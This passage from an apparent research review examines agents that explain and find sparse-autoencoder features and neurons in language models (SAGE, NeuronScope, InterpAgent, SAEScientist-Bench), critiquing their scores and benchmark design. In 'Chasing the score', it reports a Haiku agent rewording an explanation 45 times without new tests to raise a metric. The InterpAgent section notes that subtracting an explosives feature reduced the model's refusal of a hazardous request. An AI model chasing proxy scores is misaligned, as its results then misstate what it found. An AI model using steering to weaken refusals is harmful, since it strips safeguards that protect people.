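For their own comparisons, Paulo and colleagues used 100 active and 100 inactive texts per feature, so random guessing would be right half the time. They took ten active texts from each tenth of the activation range, because explanations written from the strongest examples alone often fail on weaker ones. They also asked people to rate 81 explanations against real texts. The rank correlation with those ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. It was 0.32 for the embedding score, which takes less compute and uses a small model to check whether the explanation resembles the active texts more than the inactive ones. These scores are good enough for sorting a million explanations into better and worse, but they are a less reliable target for an agent trying to perfect a single explanation.

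### SAGE

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built SAGE, an agent that considers several explanations of a feature at once and tests each of them. GPT-5 fills all four of its roles: an explainer that proposes hypotheses, a designer that writes probe texts, an analyser that reads the activations, and a reviewer that checks the evidence. One of its cases is feature 24625 of a transcoder for layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, for which Neuronpedia had the one-pass explanation "English negative contractions using 'n't'".

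1. Collect evidence. The agent takes from Neuronpedia the ten texts on which the feature is most active.
2. Propose hypotheses. The explainer lists the patterns it sees and turns them into several claims that a probe text could contradict. Its instructions ask for precision ("English -tion suffixes", not "English words") and for at least one hypothesis about what should leave the feature inactive.
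3. Write a probe text for each hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the text should activate the feature strongly.
4. Measure. The target model processes the text, and the dictionary returns the feature's activation on each token.
5. Decide. The agent accepts the hypothesis if the activation matches the prediction, and rejects it if repeated tests fail. If the match is partial, it refines the hypothesis and writes a new text. If the result contradicts the prediction outright, it keeps the hypothesis for the moment and tries a different text to find out why. Han and colleagues call this last option "refute", although the hypothesis survives it.
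6. Review and write up. Once the agent has accepted or rejected every hypothesis, or has run out of turns, the reviewer looks for gaps and contradictions. It can ask for more tests, for at most three rounds, and then writes the final explanation from the accepted hypotheses.

Probe texts with "won't" and "don't" did not activate feature 24625, so the agent dropped its general claim about "n't" and concluded that the feature detects the ending of "can't". For a feature of Gemma-2-2B, Neuronpedia's explanation mentioned thread synchronisation and locks in program code. SAGE confirmed this on Python, C++ and Java, then tested whether the feature also responds to physical locks. The sentence "He turned the lock on the door" did not activate it. In both cases, the informative tests were the texts that tested where the pattern stops.

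Han and colleagues tested SAGE on 120 features, ten from each of layers 3, 7, 11 and 23 of Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Their main measure is generative accuracy. To compute it, a language model writes new sentences from the explanation alone, and the score is the share that push the feature past half of its highest activation in the original ten texts. They also report predictive accuracy, OpenAI's simulation score. Averaged over the twelve layers, SAGE scored 0.59 on generative and 0.71 on predictive accuracy, compared with 0.30 and 0.64 for one-pass explanations that GPT-5 wrote from the same examples.

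The larger gain is in generative accuracy, the measure most similar to what the agent does during its run, when it writes texts and checks whether they activate the feature. Generative accuracy also can't reveal that an explanation is too narrow. If a feature responds to "stop" after both "don't" and "won't", a model given the explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" will write sentences with "don't stop" and score perfectly, even though the explanation misses "won't stop". SAGE's explanations are mostly narrower than Neuronpedia's, so some of the improvement could come from this. The smaller gain in predictive accuracy is better evidence, because that test uses held-out texts from high, medium and low activation levels.

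The results also vary widely by layer. Generative accuracy was 0.97 at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B but 0.23 at layer 11 of Qwen3-4B, where about three in four sentences written from an explanation failed to activate the feature strongly, even though the explanations had passed the agent's own tests. Some of those explanations are probably wrong, but the features may also be unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts in the style of a feature's activating examples, without using any written explanation, and counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores in a Gemma-2-2B dictionary, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. In a blind check, human raters found 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from real activating examples, compared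 with 83% of the real examples, so the texts were rarely at fault.

An agent can therefore write a good probe text, see no activation, and wrongly conclude that its explanation has failed. On these figures, this should happen only about one time in sixteen for well-understood features. However, the dictionaries with the most features had the lowest average sensitivity. SAGE's rule of rejecting a hypothesis only after repeated failures is a sensible precaution.

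### Splitting a neuron's behaviour into parts

*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) reports that automatic explanations are often too broad and often ignore polysemanticity, where one feature or neuron responds to several unrelated things. SAGE can handle polysemanticity by accepting more than one hypothesis. For a feature in layer 3 of Qwen3-4B, it accepted two: the lowercase word "amnesty", and a group of words containing "mst", such as "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong".

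Neurons need explanations split into separate conditions more often than SAE features do. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among four agents. A hypothesis agent reads the texts on which a neuron is most active and writes long explanations that keep every plausible cue. A decomposition agent splits these into separate conditions of one sentence each. A clustering agent groups similar conditions and picks one from each group. A refinement agent then rewrites each chosen condition, producing eight versions per round for up to five rounds and keeping the best-scoring one. GPT-4o writes all the text, and a smaller OpenAI model computes the similarities for the clustering. The order of the steps is fixed and none of the agents writes probe texts, so they are agents in a looser sense than SAGE is.

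Liu and colleagues studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. They scored each explanation by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. Refinement raised the score in every layer by roughly 0.05 to 0.10; at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, it rose from 0.52 to 0.62. The baseline was the same system without refinement, so the comparison measures the value of rewriting explanations but not whether splitting the behaviour helped. The description suggests that the final scores come from the same validation texts that refinement used to choose among up to 40 candidates. If so, part of the gain comes from selection.

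In a worked example on neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, the hypothesis agent wrote three explanations: words about calculation such as "Compute", the start of comments or blocks in code, and incomplete or faulty code. The decomposition agent turned them into 16 conditions, and the system ended with six explanations. Three of the six concern the "#" symbol or the start of a comment, and none mentions calculation. So the number of explanations is a poor estimate of how many things a neuron responds to, and the clustering can drop one of those things.

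### Where one-pass explanations fail

Parkhamchuk and Payne, in the autumn 2025 cohort of the mentoring programme SPAR, began by counting the failures of one-pass explanations, whereas the work on the agents above started from general complaints about them. They took the first 50 features of a dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and compared Delphi's explanation of each with one written by people. Explanations had to cover most of the activations, run to one or two short sentences, withstand attempts to disprove them, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen of Delphi's 50 explanations failed at least one of these criteria.

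- Seven had the wrong scope, often because the explainer had seen only the strongest examples.
- Seven described the input to a feature whose main role is to promote certain next tokens.
- Two were false. One described a feature as detecting "short substrings" when it detects tokens ending in "u".
- Three were accurate but hard to use. One spent 89 words listing days of the week and pieces of time ranges, when the pattern was dates and times in formal event announcements.

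The 38% failure rate may not hold elsewhere, because the sample comes from a single layer and the researchers judged the explanations against their own standards. The types of failure are more useful than the rate. For instance, one-pass explanation in Delphi doesn't look at the tokens a feature promotes, so the output failures follow from its design.

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent with tools aimed at each type of failure, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The agent can retrieve texts that activate the feature at different levels, and similar texts that don't activate it. It can also look up the tokens the feature promotes, steer with the feature, score a draft explanation, and save notes. They chose fixed tools over a notebook because the tools were cheaper and their transcripts were easier to read.

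They found the hypothesis-testing tool the most useful. It supports four kinds of test text, which feature 6 can illustrate. Delphi's explanation attributed this feature to the preposition "on", while the agent correctly found that it responds to nouns related to television. The four kinds of text might look like this:

- Positive: "The final was on television last night" should activate the feature. Both explanations predict that it will, so this text can't decide between them.
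- Negative: "She left her keys on the table" should leave the feature inactive if television is what matters. If "on" is what matters, it should activate it.
- Contrastive pair: "The interview was on television" and "The interview was on Tuesday" differ in one word, so a difference in activation must come from that word.
- Break test: "Television Road is closed to traffic" tries to defeat the surviving explanation by using the word as a street name.

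In one run, the agent was studying a feature for recorded evidence and tested it with sentences about music videos. The feature stayed inactive, which ruled out the simpler explanation that it responds to the word "video".

### The score for "so far"

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared the agent, Delphi and human interpretability researchers on 27 features. The humans could write test prompts and steer on Neuronpedia. Haiku 4.5 served as the judge for all three, with these average scores in percent:

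| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |

The agent and Delphi each had the best explanation for 13 features, and the humans for one. The post's summary compares the humans' detection score alone, 58%, with the average scores of the agent and Delphi. The humans' average is 67.6%, which is 14 points below the agent's rather than 24. With only 27 features, the 2-point difference between the agent and Delphi is too small to rank one above the other.

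A human explanation of feature 1 said that it activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". It scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Yet the human explanation includes everything in Delphi's. A judge that applied it correctly would mark every text with "so far" as active, and would lose points only for inactive texts that contain "thus far" or "to date", which must be too rare in ordinary writing to explain a 38-point gap. The judge, Haiku 4.5, probably couldn't apply the longer explanation, and Parkhamchuk and Payne also suspect that the qualifications confuse it. On feature 7, a human explanation about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways scored 30.5% on detection, which is worse than guessing, although it held up when the researchers tested it by hand.

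They suggest that the agent tied with Delphi either because it is too weak or because many features have no clean explanation, which would put a ceiling on the scores. They regard the human results as weak evidence for the ceiling. Some of the data also fit a ceiling. The best of the three explanations averaged 92% on the five features most concentrated on a single token and 77% on the five most scattered features.

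The human results are poor support for a fixed ceiling, though. Automated methods scored above 80 on the same features, so the features can't be what held the humans at 67.6. The judge is a more likely cause, since Paulo and colleagues found that smaller judge models produce lower scores. Scoring the human explanations again with a stronger judge would test this directly. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* also gives a reason to doubt a fixed ceiling. Its agents run experiments on new texts and revise their explanations, and on features that are difficult to interpret they predicted activations 7.7% more accurately than existing methods. One feature that had looked opaque turned out to activate on tokens that mark parallels between ideas.

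### Chasing the score

Being able to score a draft at any point affected how the Haiku agent worked. On feature 7 it began well, with five rounds of tests on four theories, but then reworded its explanation 45 times in a row without running another experiment, for a gain of 2%. In other runs it kept refining a bad hypothesis when it should have started again. The scores also influenced the researchers. As they revised the agent's instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's, because those scored well, and the two methods' scores ended up closely correlated ($r = 0.81$).

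A simple script that did no investigation beat both Delphi and the agent by trying several explanation strategies on each feature and keeping whichever scored highest. A higher score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands a feature better.

Builders can partly prevent tuning to the score by keeping the scoring tool out of the run. SAGE works this way, using the feature's own activation as feedback during the investigation, whereas NeuronScope's refinement agent receives little except past explanations and their scores. Builders can still use a hidden score to choose the agent's instructions, so the final comparison also needs a measure that nobody has used for tuning.

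Because runs were long, at 60,000 to 350,000 tokens per feature, the agent's early observations had little influence on what it wrote at the end. In several runs it reached a correct explanation partway through, continued, and finished with a worse one. Parkhamchuk and Payne added the note-taking tools for this reason, and the final explanations consistently improved when the agent reread its notes before writing. SAGE reduces the same risk by storing each hypothesis together with its probe texts and their activations.

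The agent costs $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, so explaining this one dictionary of about 16,000 features would cost at least $6,000. EleutherAI estimates that one-pass explanation costs less than a tenth of a cent per feature. The agent's explanations were usually shorter and easier to read than Delphi's, but at this price it makes sense to use the agent only on the few features that matter to an investigation or that one-pass explanation gets wrong.

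### Features that act on the output

Delphi's seven output failures involve output-centric features, which Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate make up about 15% of the features they examined. The human explanation of feature 11 in their dictionary was that the feature anticipates a next token related to applications. This explanation scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. The agent had tools to find the human explanation, including promoted-token lookup and steering, but rarely used them because a finding about the output does not improve detection or fuzzing scores.

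Detection works poorly for features best explained by the tokens they promote, even when the judge is competent. In the small model Pythia, EleutherAI found a feature that activates on function words and punctuation marks with nothing obvious in common. The tokens it promotes most are "her", "she" and "herself", so the right explanation is that it promotes female pronouns. To use that explanation in a detection test, the judge would have to work out, for each text, whether Pythia was about to make such a pronoun more likely.

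*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that can be identified only by combining the inputs that activate it with its effect on the model's output. The feature activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it brings up the concept of war in the output. Together, these facts show that it is a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

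They propose two cheap ways to obtain the output side. The first is the logit lens applied to the feature's direction $d$, with $W_U$ as the matrix that produces the logits:

$$w = W_U\, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(d).$$

The largest entries of $w$ belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most directly, and the smallest to those it suppresses. This first method needs one matrix multiplication and no input text. The second method amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 short random prompts and records which tokens' logits change most on average. It needs two runs of the model but also captures effects that pass through later layers. In both cases, a language model then turns the list of tokens into a description.

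To grade such a description, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplify the feature while the target model continues three open-ended prompts, then do the same for two other features chosen at random. The judge sees the description and the three sets of text and must pick the matching set, so guessing succeeds a third of the time. On residual-stream features of Gemma-2-2B, descriptions written from activating texts passed 49% of the time, compared with 57% for those from the matrix multiplication and 55% for those from amplification. Descriptions from activating texts were better at predicting what triggers a feature, and combinations of all three sources beat any single method on both tests. The matrix method can't describe a feature whose effect no word expresses, such as one that tracks position in the text.

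Paulo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a test that measures how much easier an explanation is to guess from steered text than from ordinary text. Features with low fuzzing scores had a slight tendency to do better on this test. One feature of Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words about reputation, but its detection score was only 0.6. How much steering can prove about a feature is a separate problem, but an agent that never sees a steering score has little reason to try steering.

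The tokens that a feature promotes can also be used to write prompts that test it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma-2-2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead because no text in its collection had activated them. They built prompts from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses, and from sentences that Gemini wrote to fit the feature's output-based descriptions. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features. For nearly three quarters of the activated features, a start-of-text marker and a single token were enough.

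## Finding the feature that represents a given concept

An agent that explains features needs someone to choose the feature first. An auditor is more likely to start with a concept, such as Portuguese or dosing instructions for medicines, and then have to find the feature that represents it in a dictionary of more than 100,000 features. Searching the existing one-pass explanations for a keyword takes seconds, but it misses features whose explanations are wrong, and Parkhamchuk and Payne found fault with 19 of the 50 explanations they checked.

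An agent can instead search by activation, running texts that express the concept through the target model and seeing which features respond. Many features are active on any given text, and most are unrelated to the concept. A Portuguese sentence about a trip to the market may activate features for shopping and the past tense as well as one for Portuguese. The agent has to rule out the unrelated features with control texts, such as the same sentence in Spanish or an English paragraph about Portugal.

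### Searching with labelled prompts

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built InterpAgent, which splits the work between two agents. FeatureFinder searches for candidates, FeatureExplainer works out what each one responds to, and a supervising agent passes requests and results between them. A request for features related to Spanish runs roughly like this:

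1. Take a set of prompts with labels, for example 500 in each of several languages.
2. Run the target model on every prompt and record how active each feature is. This gives a table with a row per prompt and a column per feature. The program rescales each row and takes logarithms, so that a few very large values don't dominate.
3. Link each prompt to the 15 others with the most similar activations, and look for densely linked groups in the resulting graph.
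4. For each feature, test whether its activations are higher on one group of prompts than on the rest.
5. Discard features whose difference is too small or could be luck, and rank the others.
6. Have a judge model screen the survivors for relevance to the concept.

Step 4 uses the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which depends only on the order of the activations. Suppose a feature's activations are 4, 5 and 6 on three Spanish prompts and 0, 0 and 5 on three English ones. Of the nine ways to pair a Spanish prompt with an English one, the Spanish prompt has the higher activation in seven and ties in one. Counting the tie as half gives 7.5 out of 9, or 83%, compared with about 50% for a feature that doesn't distinguish the two languages. With thousands of features, some will score well by chance, so the program corrects for the number of tests. It also requires a minimum effect size, which is the difference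 between the group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. The effect size in the example is about 1.5. The program's threshold is 0.3, so many weak candidates pass.

The graph in step 3 contributes less than its place in the method suggests. On 10,000 prompts in 20 languages, its groups agreed with the true languages at 0.315, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. K-means, a standard clustering method, scored 0.118. But with 17 languages and 200 prompts in each, the same settings split the prompts into 271 groups and agreement fell to 0.024, which Marin-Llobet and Ferrando attribute to the smaller amount of data. They also acknowledge that FeatureFinder needs prompts with group labels, and with agreement that low, the method must rely mostly on those labels.

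FeatureFinder has little freedom as an agent because its instructions tell it to set up the environment, run the pipeline and add no processing of its own. Programs without an agent can do similar work. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026), for example, looks for the smallest set of an image generator's features that still separates activations showing a concept from those that don't.

In layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, the statistical steps returned 8,353 candidate features for five language families, and the judge model kept 69 of them. It kept 6 of 3,394 for the Semitic languages and 30 of 753 for the Germanic languages. The outcome depends heavily on the judge, and nobody checked how many good features it rejected. The same pipeline found 13 features for mathematical notation, Python code and harmful requests across layers 0, 8 and 11. The harmful-request features appeared only in layers 8 and 11.

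Marin-Llobet and Ferrando confirmed that the surviving features were more active on prompts from their category than on random prompts. But the search had selected the features for that property, so the check is informative only if it used new prompts. Two steering tests, each on only a few prompts, add independent evidence. Adding a Spanish feature's direction changed an introduction from Michael at the University of Iowa to Carlos at the University of Costa Rica, and a holiday recommendation from Italy to España. So the feature covers Hispanic culture as well as the language. Subtracting the direction of a feature for explosives content made the instruction-tuned model less likely to refuse one hazardous request, but it still refused an unrelated one.

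### InterpAgent's explanations

FeatureExplainer keeps several competing hypotheses, as SAGE does. For each one it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls, measures the activations, and scores the hypothesis on seven metrics:

- detection, fuzzing and embedding scores, similar to those in EleutherAI's pipeline;
- the gap between active and inactive texts when a judge rates how well each fits the hypothesis;

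- the effect size and the p-value for the difference in activation between the predicted positives and the controls;
- the judge's overall rating of how well the hypothesis fits the feature's strongest examples.

The agent ranks the hypotheses on each metric and averages the ranks. It then writes a revision of the leading hypothesis to improve its weakest metrics. Poor detection, for example, suggests that the hypothesis is too broad. If two hypotheses with different meanings have similar support, the agent reports both. For one feature in layer 4, it reported "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies".

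The loop can improve an explanation. The one-pass explanation of a feature in layer 0 was "expressions related to knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting". All four revisions correctly described the feature as responding to informal French.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the one-pass explanation with four revisions of it and counted how often a revision was the best of the five. A revision won for 83% of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet driving the agent, 79% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 64% of 1,600 with GPT-4o mini. These win rates don't show that the revisions were better on average, because a revision would win 80% of the time if all five explanations were equally good. With Claude and Gemini, each of the five won between about 13% and 27% of the time, roughly what chance would produce. With GPT-4o mini, the original won 34% to 39% of the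 time, more than the 20% expected by chance.

The scores are also noisy. Two revisions for the French feature had almost the same wording but effect sizes of 1.39 and −0.72. The negative value means that the texts meant to activate the feature activated it less than the controls did. The difference probably came from the particular texts the agent wrote. The fuzzing metric is flawed too. As the paper defines it, the program highlights one or two random tokens and gives credit when the judge accepts them as the cause of the activation, so a precise explanation that leads the judge to reject them scores badly. InterpAgent's cost compares well with that of the Haiku agent from the previous section. Refining an explanation with GPT-4o mini cost $0.006 per feature, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate about $0.12 with the larger GPT-5.4.

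### Neurons in a weight-sparse model

InterpAgent can also search without a dictionary. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando applied it to a small transformer trained on Python code with most weights kept at zero. Neurons in such models tend to respond to one thing each, so InterpAgent can treat the 4,096 neurons in a layer as features. Given 100 prompts for each of 16 kinds of Python syntax, it found neurons that distinguished each kind from the others.

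The model's creators had already analysed by hand how it closes quotation marks, so the search can be checked against their results. The search recovered two of the four neurons they had identified, one for double quotation marks and one for single ones. It missed a neuron that responds to both, because the search tests for neurons that separate one category from the rest. Like a patching experiment, this kind of search can only find what differs between its prompts. It also missed the fourth neuron, whose signal shows up in a measurement that the search didn't use.

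FeatureExplainer then explained the leading neurons for 14 categories. On average, its explanations predicted with 75% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to new texts. Accuracy was 100% for try/except blocks, 69% for class definitions, and no better than chance for two categories.

### How SAEScientist-Bench scores a search

InterpAgent was given labelled prompts, whereas *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find features from only the name of a concept. It uses SAEs with 131,072 features each, at layers 9 and 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT. The 20 tasks cover 17 concepts, because earnings reports, portfolio allocation and tax filing are each tested at both layers. Six of the concepts are languages, and the others include cats, gardening advice, job postings and clinical symptom reports.

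The agent has one measurement tool. It sends the tool up to 64 texts it has written and gets back either the features most active on them or the activations of features it asks about, along with their ranks in the dictionary. It can revise its texts and candidate features as often as it likes within an hour, and then submits the number of a single feature. It has no internet access, so it can't look up the answer.

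Each task also has a reference feature, which Tan and colleagues call the Expert, and a hidden set of test texts. Eight of the texts express the concept, eight are easy to mistake for it, such as an English sentence about Portuguese grammar, and four are unrelated. The evaluator measures a feature's activation on a text by averaging its three highest token activations, so that one stray word has less influence. It then computes three scores.

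The rank score measures how prominent the feature is. For each of the eight texts that express the concept, the evaluator ranks all 131,072 features by activation and takes the average rank $r_f$ of the submitted feature and $r_{exp}$ of the reference:

$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\, r_{exp}}{r_f + r_{exp}} .$$

Equal ranks give 100, and a feature more prominent than the reference can score up to 200.

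The selectivity score uses the same count of pairs as the rank-sum test. AUROC is the share of pairs in which a text that expresses the concept activates the feature more than a control does:

$$\text{Selectivity} = 100 \times \max(0,\ 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1).$$

If AUROC is 0.83, the score is 66, and a feature at chance scores 0.

The steering score comes from 20 ordinary instructions, such as "Explain photosynthesis in two sentences". Gemma answers each one three times: normally, with the submitted feature's direction added, and with a random direction of the same length added. GPT-4o rates how strongly each answer expresses the concept, from 0 to 4. If the averages are $T_f$, $T_{base}$ and $T_{random}$, then

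$$\text{Steering} = 100 \times \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{T_f - \max(T_{base}, T_{random})}{4}\right).$$

The overall score is the plain average of the three. For the reference, that is $(100 + 98.92 + 57.75)/3 = 85.56$.

### Scores and search styles

Each agent attempted every task three times. The table's last two columns give the average number of different texts an agent wrote per task and the number of features it measured directly.

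| Driving model | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Texts | Features tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 38.9 | 32.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 77.6 | 80.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 | 51.2 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.2 | 51.6 |
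| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.57 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 | 37.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.57 | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 | 83.4 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 115.1 | 20.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.34 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 | 51.4 | 22.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.27 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 | 32.5 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 87.9 | 21.9 |

The top three are too close to rank, since the overall scores of Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 varied by about two points from run to run. Sol and Luna ran in OpenAI's Codex, while the other eight models ran in the coding tool Cursor, so some of the differences between models may come from the software around them. Individual answers also varied between runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most consistent agent, submitted the same feature in all three runs on 55% of tasks, and GLM-5.2 did so on 20%.

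More searching didn't bring higher scores. Sol wrote three times as many texts as Kimi K3 and finished six places lower. Kimi usually settled on a candidate from its first search and searched again for others in only 17% of its investigations. But GLM-5.2 searched again even less often and came second to last, so stopping early doesn't by itself explain Kimi's success.

Tan and colleagues' comparison of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 doesn't support their conclusion that rigorous testing of hypotheses determines success. Opus 5 was the more careful agent, but it finished only 0.4 points ahead and submitted the reference feature about as often as Sonnet 5 (25 of 60 runs, compared with 24). When Opus 5 submitted something else, it had usually measured the reference feature and rejected it (27 runs, compared with 9 for Sonnet 5). Sonnet 5 had more often seen the reference feature in a list and never tested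 it (21 runs, compared with 5 for Opus 5).

### The Portuguese task

Sol's attempt at the Portuguese task shows how the three scores can diverge. Sol first retrieved the 80 most active features on each of eight Portuguese passages. None of those lists included feature 49607, which it eventually submitted. Sol then widened the search to the top 500, where it reported finding the feature for nine of twelve Portuguese texts, and compared it with other candidates on new texts.

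One rival, feature 68458, had an activation of 33.83 on a Portuguese passage about Sunday mornings and almost as high on a Galician translation of it, but it was inactive on a Portuguese request for a restaurant table. Feature 49607 had an activation of only about 7 on both Portuguese texts, but it was inactive on a Spanish translation and on an English paragraph about the Portuguese language. Sol also tested whether the feature needed connected prose. Its activation was 1.01 on "Obrigado" ("thank you") alone, 2.58 on a list of Portuguese words, and 8.48 on a full sentence beginning with "Obrigado".

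The submitted feature had perfect selectivity and a steering score of 88.75, higher than the reference's 85.00. But its average rank on the test texts was 642.6, far worse than the reference's 13, so its rank score was $100 \times 26/655.6 = 3.97$. Its overall score was 64.24, compared with 95.00 for the reference.

Sol had a good reason to reject the reference feature, which activated more strongly on an English paragraph about the Portuguese language (33.67) than on either Portuguese passage in the same test. Opus 4.8 found a similar problem with a French paragraph about Brazil, on which the reference reached 45.58. Kimi K3 submitted the reference and scored 95, but its control was an English paragraph about Portugal's beaches and wine, on which the feature happened to be inactive.

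The reference feature's perfect selectivity in this task depends on which controls the benchmark uses. Its weakest activation on a Portuguese test sentence was 14.4, and its strongest on a control was 13.0. If Sol's English paragraph had replaced one of the twelve controls, the score would have dropped from 100 to 83. Tan and colleagues also used the test texts to select the reference features, whereas the agents never saw them. This may explain some or all of the selectivity gap between the best agent (92.91) and the reference (98.92).

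The rank score gives an inactive feature the worst possible rank, 131,072. A feature that matched the Portuguese reference on seven texts and was inactive on the eighth would have an average rank of about 16,400 and a score of 0.16 out of 100. The score is therefore a poor measure of a feature's quality once the feature is inactive on even one text.

### Measurements that agents read well and badly

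Opus 5 made a more obvious mistake on the same task. It wrote a Portuguese passage about a trip to the bakery and translated it into Spanish and English, which was a sound test because only the language varied. The feature it submitted had an activation of 3.81 on the Portuguese version, 1.19 on the Spanish and 4.50 on the English. The feature can't be a Portuguese detector, since it activated most strongly on English, but Opus 5 submitted it anyway and scored 13.9 overall. On the test texts, the feature was inactive on two of the eight Portuguese sentences.

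Opus 5 did much better with cats. On "My cat sleeps on the windowsill", the most active feature in the dictionary was number 19127, at 32.92, just ahead of the reference feature at 30.96, so choosing the most active feature would have been wrong. Opus 5 then tested texts that contain the letters "cat" but aren't about cats. On a text about a copycat killer, feature 19127 rose to 44.00 and the reference fell to 1.27. On one about a catalytic converter, the values were 24.54 and 0. It also tried texts that describe cats through other cues, such as purring, where the reference reached 45.92. It rejected 19127 and submitted the reference.

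Tan and colleagues conclude that feature 19127 detects the letter string "cat", but this is doubtful. In the Portuguese task, which uses the same layer, Kimi K3 rejected a feature with the same number because its activation was 35.33 on an English passage about a market and 39.75 on the Spanish version. Neither passage contains "cat". If this is the same feature, it probably responds to very many texts. Opus 5's controls couldn't reveal this because both contained the letters "cat". A sentence about a dog would have revealed it. Opus 5 was still right to reject the feature, but an agent asked to explain it on this evidence would have given a wrong answer.

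GLM-5.2 designed good tests for a feature representing clinical symptom reports but misread the result of one. It eliminated a feature that responded to anything medical, one that didn't respond to a sore throat, and one that responded more strongly to a customer's complaint about a damaged product. The remaining candidate responded to both symptom reports, but it also had an activation of 70.25 on a patient history with no symptoms, about a married accountant who doesn't smoke. GLM-5.2 treated this activation as negligible in its report and submitted the feature, which seems to respond to the format of medical notes. When the evaluator steered Gemma with the feature and asked it to introduce itself, Gemma's answer described a 32-year-old man with hypertension and type 2 diabetes.

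### What the steering gap measures

The best agent's steering score was 31.47, compared with 57.75 for the reference. The agents submitted features without seeing how steering them changed Gemma's output, because the rules limited them to a workspace and a measuring tool that returned only activations and ranks. The score therefore measures how well features chosen from activations work for steering. Tan and colleagues take the gap as evidence that agents lag in causal validation, but the agents couldn't run steering experiments, so the score can't measure their skill at them.

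The evaluator also set the steering strength differently for the reference feature and for other features. The reference had a fixed strength for each task. For any other feature, the evaluator tried five strengths, from half to one and a half times the reference's, on five practice prompts. It discarded any strength at which even one answer broke down into repetition or nonsense, then chose from the rest the one that produced the most words related to the concept. If all five failed, it tried much weaker strengths. Trying several strengths helps an agent's feature, but discarding some can leave it steered more weakly than the reference. In the Portuguese task, the features from Sol and Opus 4.8 ended up at the reference's own strength of 160, so the rule made no difference there. Its effect on the other tasks is unknown, but scoring the reference features under the same rule would show it.

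Using public steering presets as references matters less. The only preset Tan and colleagues name is the cat feature from Neuronpedia, and every agent got the same steering score on that task. For features without a preset, they describe a selection based only on activations.

For most agents, the steering score depends largely on how often they submitted the reference feature. Opus 5, for example, submitted it in 25 of 60 runs. If those runs earned the reference's average score of 57.75, they account for about 24 points of Opus 5's overall average of 29, and the other 35 runs averaged about 8.

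Activations did contain some information about steering that the agents could have used. These are the six features that the ten agents submitted for Portuguese in one round of runs:

| Feature | Submitted by | Weakest activation on 8 Portuguese texts | Strongest activation on 12 controls | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41424 (reference) | Kimi K3 | 14.4 | 13.0 | 85.00 |
| 49607 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.6 | 1.9 | 88.75 |
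| 27283 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 | 9.4 | 84.38 |
| 68458 | Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 114418 | Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 | 0 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 84579 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 4.6 | 0 |

The three features that were active on every Portuguese sentence all made Gemma answer in Portuguese, and the three that missed at least one sentence did not. Strength mattered much less, since Sol's feature was the weakest of the three that worked and steered best. Six features from one task can't establish a rule, but testing on a few more ordinary Portuguese sentences would have ruled out the features that seven of the ten agents submitted.

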